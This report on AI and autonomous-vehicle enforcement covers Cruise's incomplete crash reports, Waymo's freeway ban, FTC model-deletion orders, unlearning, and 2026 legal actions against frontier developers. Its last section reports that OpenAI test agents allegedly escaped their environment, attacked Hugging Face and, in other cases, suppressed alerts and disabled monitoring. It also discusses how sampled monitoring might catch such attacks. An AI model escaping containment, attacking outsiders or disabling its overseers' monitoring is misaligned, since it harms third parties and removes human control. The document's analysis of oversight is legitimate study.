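The California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit on 24 October on two grounds. The car's second movement suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely to a crash involving a pedestrian. Cruise had also made it harder for the department to judge the vehicles' safety by not disclosing that movement. Better software would have addressed only the first ground. The DMV suspended the company's permit for public service the same day.

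The later penalties all concerned reporting:

- In June 2024 the CPUC approved a settlement of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge had asked why it should not pay the higher sum.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*.
- In November 2024 it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but hold off pursuing it while the company meets their terms.

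The criminal case is the strongest evidence because Cruise admitted the charge. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise gave NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators.

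The law firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, had reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, none of them regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. However, Cruise had openly discussed the dragging with the city's police and fire departments on 3 October, which would be unusual for a company trying to hide it.

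According to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a company can break the commission's rules by omitting essential facts even if it did not mean to mislead, so good intentions might not have protected Cruise.

The NHTSA order also required Cruise to report every 90 days for two years on its mileage by postal district, its software updates, and its known traffic violations, including those that brought no ticket. Cruise also had to report the safety measures it used and the results that would make it expand or cut back. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so these duties, like Rite Aid's testing programme, were hardly put into practice.

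### What authorities credited

Prosecutors explained why they agreed to defer the case. Cruise had:

- promptly told the government about its internal investigation and offered to cooperate;
- investigated thoroughly and published the findings;
- pointed out facts the government would want to know, and shared information it could not otherwise have obtained, including some privileged documents;
- made witnesses available;
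- made sure that the employees it held responsible no longer worked there, and improved its operations.

Cruise did all of this after learning that the government was investigating, so the list shows how a company can limit the damage but doesn't show what an adequate first report looks like.

NHTSA also accepted Cruise's review of its older crash reports, which found four that needed more detail. NHTSA would release Cruise from further civil penalties over every crash report it had filed before the order, once Cruise paid the penalty and met the order's requirements. A company that suspects its old reports are incomplete has good reason to seek similar terms.

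### Waymo: good averages and a specific fault

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, ran into trouble despite a strong safety record. Its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November.

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent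 hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt at the construction site and no cars had collided. It also paused freeway rides in other states.

The 82 percent figure does not address the DMV's concern, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anything never appears in the crash data. Even crashes in construction zones would barely change the figure. If human drivers would have had 270 injury crashes over the same distance (an invented number), Waymo's cars would have had about 49. Ten more, all in construction zones, would bring the total to 59, still 78 percent fewer than the human drivers, though road workers would be in far more danger.

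Because of the restriction, some passengers will take the freeway with human drivers, who crash more often according to Waymo's figures. But the DMV restricted Waymo only on the roads where the problem arose, whereas it had stopped all of Cruise's driverless operations. Waymo's franker reporting may have contributed to the milder treatment, but Cruise's car had also injured someone, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the reporting made a difference.

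A recall in this industry usually means that the company notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and updates the software. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall earlier in 2026, but those repairs did not solve the problem. In November Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488, the whole fleet. When Waymo filed these recalls, it was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

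NHTSA is also checking whether a December 2025 recall stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. It opened the query because most of the reported incidents happened after the corrected software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This does not prove that the repair failed, because the later period may have included more cars and more miles. NHTSA would need to compare the share of encountered buses that the cars passed before and after the update.

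### A procedure for the next incident

| Step | What the company does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | Copies system data, photographs and staff messages, suspends automatic deletion, and interviews witnesses at once | Quinn Emanuel's criticism: Cruise's full video was ready at 2:14 am, but staff were not alerted until 6:28, and nobody interviewed the remote operators for over a week |
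| State what is unknown | Separates facts from assumptions and gives a date for the next update | Inferred from Cruise's draft press points, which had the car stopping "immediately" before staff had seen the full video |
| Send complete records | Sends the whole record and describes the worst part in words | Faulted by the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA |
| Correct earlier statements | Amends its reports and tells everyone who received the old version | NHTSA faulted Cruise's second report and accepted the four amended older ones |
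| Fix and retest | Reproduces the failure, repairs it, and keeps measuring that behaviour after release | The DMV required Cruise to correct the deficiencies, and NHTSA is checking Waymo's school-bus repair |

Admitting uncertainty does not excuse leaving out known facts. According to one employee, Cruise opened its NHTSA briefing by saying it was still gathering information, but more than 100 of its staff already knew about the dragging.

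The energy supplier from the earlier sample assessment could write: "On 3 March our chatbot wrongly told a customer in debt that she could skip a payment, and she lost her payment plan. We have searched 40 percent of the logs and found the same answer in two other conversations. We do not yet know why the control failed. We will report again on 10 March."

Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer approve every crash report. It also advised keeping the crisis team together until the crisis is over. Cruise had disbanded its team in less than 24 hours, which left nobody clearly responsible for noticing that the company had told the regulators too little.

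Retesting takes more evidence than companies may expect. If a fleet used to enter one in every 1,000 closures it met (an invented rate), it would have to meet about 3,000 without entering one before the company could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen. This estimate comes from the 3/*n* rule.

### What a usable log holds

| Field | In the Cruise crash | For the energy supplier's chatbot |
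|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera and laser-sensor data, including a side camera that showed the woman's legs | The customer's message and the account records the chatbot used |
| Output | "Side impact", followed by the decision to pull over | The exact answer |
| System version | The software and the map, which contained an error | The model, its instructions and the approved text that day |
| Permissions | The car could move again after a side impact without asking anyone | The chatbot could read accounts but not change payment plans |
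| Human action | What the remote operators saw and did | Whether an adviser stepped in, and when |
| Outcome | The woman's injuries and the distance the car dragged her | The lost payment plan and what the company did to restore it |

The car's own data let Exponent reconstruct the crash to fractions of a second, but Cruise's records of its staff were much less detailed. The incident database showed who had opened the file on the crash but not which photographs they had looked at, so Quinn Emanuel could not always tell who knew what. For each disclosure, a company should therefore also log which file it showed, to whom, when, and whether it played to the end. All entries should use the same time zone, because some of Cruise's documents used universal time and the investigators had to convert them to local time.

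### Does candour invite penalties?

A company's lawyers may reasonably advise it to say little, because a regulator or an injured person can use any admission against it. Full disclosure would not have removed the DMV's first ground for acting against Cruise, and NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise's cars two weeks after receiving the full video.

Cruise paid over $2.1 million in penalties and faced a criminal charge for incomplete reports about an event that began with another driver's crime. Italy's Garante treated OpenAI's failure to report a data breach as a separate violation, in a decision that a court later annulled. Cruise's omission was unlikely to stay hidden because several agencies had partial information, and the DMV learned from one of them that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

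The cases cannot prove that a company always benefits from reporting in full. They include only the omissions that regulators discovered, and $2.1 million is a modest sum for a company backed by GM. Cruise also received its credit only after the government had begun to investigate, so its case does not show how much leniency a prompt and complete report would earn. A company can reduce the legal risk of reporting by describing what happened and leaving out opinions about fault, which NHTSA's form does not require in its description of a crash.

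## Deleting data and models under an order

Cruise could correct its reports and repair its software, but a company that trained a model on data it had no right to use may have to destroy the model as well as the data, because the model stays useful after the data is gone. Lawyers call this a model deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC issued the first one in 2019. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Lee (2025) counts at least nine FTC settlements with such a clause since then. The EDPB confirmed in its Opinion on AI models that European authorities can make the same demand.

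### Seven orders

The FTC's earlier remedies made companies pay money and sometimes delete data, but let them keep their models. When the FTC fined Google in September 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because Google kept a prediction algorithm that the data had made more valuable. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the FTC's shift to ordering the deletion of models, which began two months later.

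| Case | What the authority objected to | What had to go |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Its app promised not to collect identifiable information, then gathered data on over 50 million Facebook users | The data, and any algorithm or equation that came from it even in part |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app switched on face recognition by default for most users, trained its own software on their pictures, and kept photos after users closed their accounts | Photos from closed accounts, face data of users who had not consented, and any model built partly from users' face data |
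| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Their weight-loss app took data from children as young as eight without proper notice to parents or their consent | Data without parental consent, and any model built partly from the children's data |
| Ring, 2023 | Hundreds of employees and contractors could watch customers' home videos | Recordings and face data from before March 2018, and models built from them |
| Amazon Alexa, 2023 | It kept children's voice recordings and undermined parents' deletion requests | Data only |
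| Rite Aid, 2024 | It used facial recognition on shoppers without reasonable precautions | Shoppers' photos and videos, and any data or model derived from them |
| Alipay, 2025 (South Korea) | Kakao Pay and Apple passed it the data of about 40 million Kakao Pay users without proper consent | A model that rated how likely a user was to run short of funds |

Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed and did not oppose the FTC's decision. The other US companies settled, so the objections listed for them in the table are allegations. South Korea's privacy regulator did make findings. It fined Kakao Pay and Apple, and ordered Alipay, which had received the data, to destroy the model.

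Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on model deletion and no statute written for it. Texas asked a court in 2022 to make Meta destroy any neural network trained on Texans' unlawfully captured face data, but the parties settled without that term. A judge might therefore refuse to order the deletion that these companies accepted. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Section 13(b) does not let the FTC recover past profits. Wilf-Townsend's reply, as Margot Kaminski describes it in a review for the online law journal Jotwell, is that deletion takes no money and governs what the company does next. Kaminski suspects that the FTC was building a substitute for the powers it had lost, which would explain why these clauses became more common after 2021.

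The Everalbum and WW orders let the companies keep some of their data only if they obtained consent before a deadline. Everalbum could keep the face data of users who gave express consent, and WW could keep a child's records if a parent had received notice and agreed. Neither order made this exception for models. Each defined the models to destroy by the source of their training data, so a company had to destroy those models even if it obtained consent after training.

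The Alexa order also restricted training without requiring Amazon to destroy a model. Amazon had to delete certain data and could no longer use it to improve its products. This costs a company with one large speech system much less than destroying the model would, and the company keeps whatever the system had already learned.

### Unlawful data and harmful use

Lee, a law professor, argues that authorities now use one name for two remedies. One of them, data-based deletion, targets a model because the company got its training data unlawfully, regardless of what the model does. It rests on the idea that nobody should profit from a wrong, which is also why US courts exclude evidence that the police obtained through an illegal search.

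Use-based deletion, like a product recall, removes a model because it hurts people, even if the company had every right to the data. Lee's example is a hiring tool, developed and later abandoned by Amazon, that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon edited the tool to ignore such terms but could not be sure it wouldn't discriminate in some other way. The tool had only one purpose, so scrapping it removed the harm and left nobody else worse off.

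A recall does not always require destruction. Kaminski's review describes recalls that range from warning labels and minor repairs to a halt in production and refunds. The EU's AI Act also lets authorities order a company to withdraw or recall a system.

The FTC objected to how Rite Aid used facial recognition, but the deletion clause in its order covered shoppers' photographs and any models built from them, not the vendors' matching software. Lee points out that Rite Aid did not develop models, so the requirement to delete them had little effect on the company, and that deleting models would not stop employees from accusing the wrong people. She is right about the models, but deleting the photographs mattered because poor images on the watchlist had caused many of the false alerts. Without the clause, Rite Aid could have kept them and loaded them into a new system after the five-year ban.

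Lee's other objections concern who bears the loss. If a data broker collects photographs illegally and assures a developer that they were collected legally, data-based deletion destroys the developer's model but does not penalise the broker. The order can also hurt companies whose products are built on the model. If a CV screener built on a general language model discriminates, and an authority has the language model destroyed, an email summariser built on the same model stops working too, although it never harmed anyone.

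A deployer's contract should require the developer to tell it quickly if an authority orders the model's deletion. The deployer should also know which other model it could switch to and how long that would take.

### How much bad data should condemn a model?

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule. If any of the training data was unlawful, the company must delete the whole model, regardless of what it knew or how much the data contributed. He quotes an estimate that GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train. If the developer of a model that expensive had unknowingly included 1,000 unlawfully obtained documents among billions, the rule would cost the developer $78,000 per document, even if the model would have been just as good without them.

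None of the FTC's cases went that far, and Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion was plausibly reasonable in all of them. He worries that as models get bigger and private claimants seek the same remedy, someone with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a large settlement to withdraw. He wants courts to ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the company was, whom deletion would hurt, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

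The amount of data is a poor guide to how much it contributes to a model's value. Lee gives the example of a legal assistant that Thomson Reuters based on GPT-4 and trained further on more than 30,000 legal questions. Those questions were a tiny part of the model's training data, but they probably supplied most of its value to lawyers. By contrast, GPT-4 would be worth almost the same if its developer had left out Shakespeare.

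Kaminski objects that valuing the data would bring back a problem that deletion avoids, since privacy harms are hard to price. Her objection is strongest when the data contributed moderately to the product. When it contributed a great deal or almost nothing, a company can often show this by training a small model twice, with and without the disputed data. If the face-matching error rate rises from 2 percent to 9 percent without the data (invented figures), the product depends heavily on it. If the rate stays at 2 percent, the company can argue for a narrower order, though a small model may not behave like the full one.

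The case for a blunt rule is deterrence. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that these orders should make clear to companies that illicit collection of training data is "not worth it". An order can do that only if it harms the company that receives it. Cambridge Analytica had closed before the FTC issued its order, and Rite Aid had no models of its own to lose, so two of the best-known orders are unlikely to have deterred anyone through their effect on the company itself. Everalbum is a better test because it had used its customers' photographs to develop its own face recognition technology.

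### OkCupid, Clarifai and the FTC's change of course

On 30 March 2026 the FTC sued the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas, and settled with them the same day. It alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with their locations and other details, despite promising not to share personal information in this way. The recipient had no business relationship with OkCupid, but OkCupid's founders had invested in it, and OkCupid set no limits on how the recipient could use the photos. The FTC also alleged that the companies had concealed the transfer since 2014 and tried to obstruct its investigation.

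The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) does not bind the recipient, Clarifai, a facial recognition company. The order bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. It lasts 20 years. OkCupid and Match neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and they paid nothing. The order does not require anyone to delete photos or models.

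The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), but the company still deleted the data. On 7 April it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, according to a document that Reuters saw. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not passed the data on, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026).

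Legally, then, Clarifai acted by choice, but it was under some pressure in practice, because a company has little reason to send the FTC a certificate unless it expects the agency to care. The evidence for both deletions depends on Clarifai's own word. It sent the FTC a certificate about the photographs, but the account of the models comes from what it told a politician's office.

The deletion also came about 12 years after the transfer. Any model that Clarifai trained on the photographs in 2014 would have been obsolete by 2026, and the company had already had years to profit from it or use what it had learned to build better ones.

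On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador spoke at a privacy conference in Washington. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that he described deleting data and algorithms as among the measures "viewed as the more extreme", but said that "all options are definitely on the table". Grande (2026) reports in *FTC's Meador Eyeing Platform Design In Kids' Safety Reviews* that he also said the agency could impose more "extreme" remedies when necessary. Meador was speaking for himself, according to IAPP (2026), the association that ran the conference, but he holds one of the commission's two votes. Hughes and Whitford add that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy also required no deletion.

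Kelley Drye (2026), the law firm that represented Match and OkCupid in the settlement, reports that Meador's main question about any remedy is whether it adequately solves the harm alleged in the complaint. The OkCupid order does badly on that test. The alleged harm was that a facial recognition company held three million people's pictures, and a ban on future misstatements does not get them back. Clarifai's own decision to delete the pictures did more for the users than the order did. The FTC could hardly have ordered Clarifai to act without bringing a case against it, but it could have made OkCupid ask Clarifai in writing to delete the pictures, as it made Rite Aid write to everyone who had received shoppers' photographs.

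The FTC's present commissioners seem less likely than their predecessors to ask a company to delete a model, but companies should not take this as permission. A later Commission could return to the practice, and state attorneys general, private claimants, and authorities in Europe and South Korea do not need the FTC's agreement to act.

### Carrying out an order

The deletion clause in the FTC's Rite Aid order is a good model for the work, because it gives dates and names the proof required. It ran in this order:

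1. **Within 45 days, delete.** Rite Aid had to destroy all photos and videos of customers that it had used or collected for facial recognition, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them "in whole or in part".
2. **Swear to it.** By the same date it had to send the FTC a written statement, under penalty of perjury, that everything was gone.
3. **Within 60 days, find and instruct the recipients.** Rite Aid had to identify every third party that had received the material, except government bodies. It had to send each one the complaint and the order, explain that the FTC alleged unfair use, describe the data, tell the recipient to delete it, and demand written confirmation.
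4. **Within 10 days of each reply, forward it to the FTC.**

The exception for government bodies means that Rite Aid did not have to ask the police to delete any pictures it had given them.

The hard part comes before deletion, when a company has to trace the data from the original files to every dataset that includes them, then to the models it trained on those datasets and anything it built on those models. If a team trained a second model on the first one's output, the second is arguably a derived model too. Copies also sit in backups, on test servers and on customers' phones.

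Whoever signs the sworn statement needs more than a colleague's assurance, so a sensible company would have the person in charge of each system sign a short record of what they deleted, from where, when, and how they checked that it was gone. The Rite Aid clause applies "unless prohibited by law", which matters if a court has ordered the company to preserve the same files as evidence in another case. The company should then restrict access to the files, record who can open them, and tell the authority, since it cannot truthfully swear that they no longer exist.

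Recipients may refuse to delete the data because they are not parties to the order. Lee thinks the FTC could treat a refusal as a reason to act against the recipient, but nobody has tested this. A better protection is a contract signed before the data is shared that requires the recipient to delete it on request and confirm the deletion in writing. According to the FTC, OkCupid had no such contract.

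### Three models and one missing record

A hypothetical company runs a photo app. In March it began training models on pictures from users who had never agreed to that, and an authority has now ordered it to delete the pictures and every model derived from them. The company has three models.

| Model | Built from | Cost to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | Users' photos, 5 percent of them without consent | €200,000 |
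| Album suggestions | The face search model, trained further on purchase records | €100,000 |
| Colour correction for prints | Licensed pictures only | €900,000 |

If the company kept no records, nobody there can swear that the colour model was trained without users' photos. An engineer may remember that the team used licensed pictures, but the team also had access to users' photos, and a false statement under oath is a crime. The company therefore has to delete all three models, and rebuilding them costs €1.2 million.

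If the company has a list of the datasets behind each model and of which models were built from others, it deletes two models and pays €300,000. It has to delete album suggestions because that model was built from face search, even though the purchase records used to train it were lawful.

If the company also saved dated versions of its models, it may lose even less. Suppose it built album suggestions on the January version of face search, which predates the unlawful photos. It would then have to delete only the current face search model. The company pays €200,000 to rebuild that model and can run the January version in the meantime.

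The cost of deletion varies sixfold for the same violation. Ben Winters, then at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told CyberScoop in 2023 that an agency would probably not be charitable to a company that had failed to track its data, and that such a company would end up having to delete more than necessary.

For each dataset, the record needs to list the source, the date, the permission that covers it, and everyone who received a copy. For each model, it needs to list the exact versions of the datasets, the parent model if there was one, the date, and the places where copies run. The record should also include data used only to test a model or choose its settings, because an authority could argue that the model derives from that data too. An engineer can fill in the record within minutes when training starts, but reconstructing it three years later, after the engineer has left,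 may be impossible.

Although such records also show an authority exactly what the company did, a company without them would face the larger deletion, and under the GDPR the lack of records is itself a breach.

### Unlearning as a substitute

A developer that spent tens of millions of dollars on a model will want to remove the unlawful data's influence and keep the rest of the model. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used certain data, without retraining it from scratch.

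A developer that applies training method *A* to data *D* gets the model *A*(*D*). If it has to remove part of the data, *F*, the goal is the model it would have got without that part, *A*(*D* without *F*). Retraining on the remaining data gives exactly that model, but requires another full training run.

A developer can reduce the retraining needed after a deletion order by splitting the data into 20 parts in advance, training a small model on each, and combining their answers. If all the unlawful data is in one part, the developer retrains only that part's model, which takes about 5 percent of the original computation. But 100 unlawful photos scattered at random would almost certainly fall in nearly all 20 parts, so the developer should track where data comes from and group it by source from the start. Each small model is also trained on only a twentieth of the data and will usually be less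 accurate, which makes the method unattractive for large language models, whose developers train one network on everything.

For those models, developers mostly adjust the finished network instead. A common approach looks for weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) that make the following quantity as small as possible:

error on the data to keep − *λ* × error on the data to remove

The minus sign rewards errors on the removed material, and *λ* sets how strongly. If *λ* is too low, the model retains that material, and if it is too high, the model also loses information it should keep. The formula does not guarantee that the result matches the model the developer would have got without the data.

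An engineer can delete a customer's address from a database by removing a row, but *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) observes that deletion is not well defined for language models, because the same weights encode many facts. It also doubts that training a model through human feedback to withhold information would satisfy a privacy law, because the model may still contain the information. If a developer removes a news article about a woman's bankruptcy, the model may still retain that fact from three other articles. A company has to say whether it is removing the article's influence or the fact itself, because a model can pass a test for one and fail a test for the other.

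*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) notes that unlearning for people's privacy and unlearning to repair corrupted training data have different aims and measures of success. It covers only corrupted data in models that sort items into categories, so a good result there is little evidence that a chatbot has forgotten a person.

Most of the work is therefore checking that the material is gone. Asking the model directly about it is the weakest test, because a model that has only been trained not to output the material also passes. Stronger checks reword or translate the question, look for traces of the material in the model's internal activity, or train the model a little more on related material to see whether the knowledge comes back.

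The last check needs a similar model that never saw the removed data as a comparison, because any model learns something from extra training. Suppose a developer has 500 questions about that data. The original model answers 80 percent of them, the unlearned model 6 percent, and the comparison model 5 percent. The developer then gives the last two the same short extra training, on material that does not contain the answers. If the unlearned model rises to 55 percent and the comparison model to 9 percent, the unlearned model had kept the knowledge. These figures are invented, but any developer that offers unlearning in place of deletion should have real ones. The comparison model is expensive because it has to be trained without the data, which is what the developer hoped to avoid. Using a smaller pair of models is cheaper but less convincing.

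Even an unlearned model that passed every check would probably not satisfy the orders issued so far, because they cover any model developed "in whole or in part" from the data. Wilf-Townsend would let courts consider unlearning as a narrower remedy, but a company can rely on it only if its order allows it. A developer that wants this option should raise it during the negotiations. It could offer the authority a test plan, an outside tester, a limit on how much of the removed knowledge may return, and a date on which it will delete the model if that limit is exceeded.

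## The 2026 actions against frontier developers

No enforcement order, including one to delete a model, can undo what an AI agent has already done to someone else's computers. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets, for about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had reached five customer data sets.

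California has since sued OpenAI, and the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's complaint gives only the state's account, and the FTC has not accused anyone. No court had ruled by early December, and no later filing in California's case appears to be public.

### What California alleges

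California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning the state has reason to believe them but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

California alleges that OpenAI builds protections into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out during training and experiments. Testers can have good reason to do this, because they learn little about what a model could do for an attacker if the model refuses to try. But without those protections, only the test environment and the people watching it protect outsiders. California says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task, yet ran them without proper oversight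 in an environment they could break out of.

OpenAI also allegedly "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The difference matters because the state accuses OpenAI of acting knowingly, and ignoring a sign means having seen it. OpenAI's internal messages should show whether it saw the signs, much as Cruise's internal chat showed who had heard about the dragging.

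OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state says about 700 agents took roughly 17,600 hostile actions. The state also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities.

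Those figures suggest that even light monitoring could have caught the attack. If reviewers had checked a random one in every 5,000 agent actions, the chance of missing all 17,600 hostile actions would have been about 3 percent. If OpenAI's agents took 10 million actions a day (an invented number), that would mean 2,000 checks a day, or about four people's work at a minute per check. But the reviewers would have to recognise an attack from a single action, and the agents must not be able to alter the log. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

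For these reasons, California calls OpenAI's public assurances of robust model monitoring and secure testing environments misleading.

### Over 80 incidents, 27 of them public

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had disclosed only 27 of these, about a third, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives the number as 28. According to Focal News, the victims the state mentions but does not name include city and state bodies, a law enforcement agency, a federal agency, schools and small businesses.

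How bad the gap is depends on what counts as losing control. An agent that opened a forbidden web page could count the same as one that broke into a health database. OpenAI may have published the serious cases and left out the trivial ones, or it may have published the ones outsiders had already noticed. The state says it cannot tell which because OpenAI refused to give details of every incident. A developer can avoid this suspicion by publishing the total number of incidents, the rule it uses to decide which ones to describe, and a one-line entry for each of the rest.

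Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. The office says it received publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

### The legal theories and the remedies

California relies on general laws, as the FTC usually does. Its Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The claim about misleading assurances resembles a deception charge under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the one about weak safeguards resembles an unfairness charge. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, the state can also use it to enforce other statutes, which could matter for SB 53, California's law on frontier developers.

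The other theory is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It does not depend on anything OpenAI said, so it could still succeed if a court found the company's assurances accurate. It is also riskier, because Hugging Face is one company and OpenAI could answer that an attack on a few organisations does not interfere with a right that everybody shares. California argues that any service connected to the internet could be next, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state's case will be stronger if it can show that many of the 80 incidents affected unrelated outsiders.

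The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and end the nuisance. It also asks for restitution, the surrender of profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. Eighty incidents and two defendants would come to $400,000. If the judge instead counted each customer who relied on a misleading assurance, a hypothetical one million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

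The wording of any order may matter more than the money. In October 2025 the California Attorney General's Office finished a long investigation of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". The concessions may be more precise than this, but a duty to prioritise safety would be as hard to enforce as the order requiring LabMD to be reasonable. A judge could more easily enforce a ban on live internet access for any model that OpenAI tests without its usual protections, or a deadline for reporting each escape.

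### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. That claim is hard to reconcile with the state's description of the subpoena response, and the documents that could resolve the conflict are not public.

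Some evidence suggests that other developers share the problem. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them. Four days before California acted, several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same state law. They allege in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that developers were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Because this is a private lawsuit, it does not show what an authority would accept.

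Other companies having the same failing does not excuse it, however, and the Cologne court was not persuaded when Meta pointed to what other AI companies do. OpenAI's argument works better as a case for rules that bind all its competitors than as a defense of its own tests.

The suit also complicates the advice to report incidents in full. Some of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's publications, including the October report on disabled monitoring and a later one that found more capable models harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that they should publish less. But the most damaging number in the complaint concerns incidents that OpenAI did not publish, and it would have been larger if OpenAI had withheld the others too.

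### The FTC investigation

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. The agency had opened it before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have been the original reason for the investigation. In mid-October an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency did not describe its demands, but Axios reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

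That list fits Section 5 well. Incident records could show whether anyone was injured, and records of safeguards could show whether the company could have prevented the injury. The FTC can compare the promises in privacy policies with what the company did.

METR's inclusion is more surprising, since it does not sell AI models. In August it published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The FTC has not explained its interest in METR, but it may want the records mainly as evidence about the developers, because Section 5 generally covers only organisations run for profit. Evaluators should expect that an authority may one day read their test notes, their contracts with developers and any findings they agreed not to publish.

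Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking at a Reuters event on 25 September, criticised companies for describing AI agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to escape liability. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thought existing consumer protection and product liability law should come first, and new laws only if those proved insufficient.

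This departs less from his Rytr dissent than it may seem, because that dissent concerned a toolmaker's liability for its customers' deception, and there was no customer between OpenAI and its test agents. His comparison fits the attack imperfectly because no one has alleged that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The harder question is how much care a company owes when its tool does something nobody asked for.

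Section 5 can address that question because neither deception nor unfairness requires intent. Hacking law is harder to apply. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, requires a person to access a computer intentionally. An authority that wants to take action over an autonomous agent will therefore probably turn to consumer protection law.

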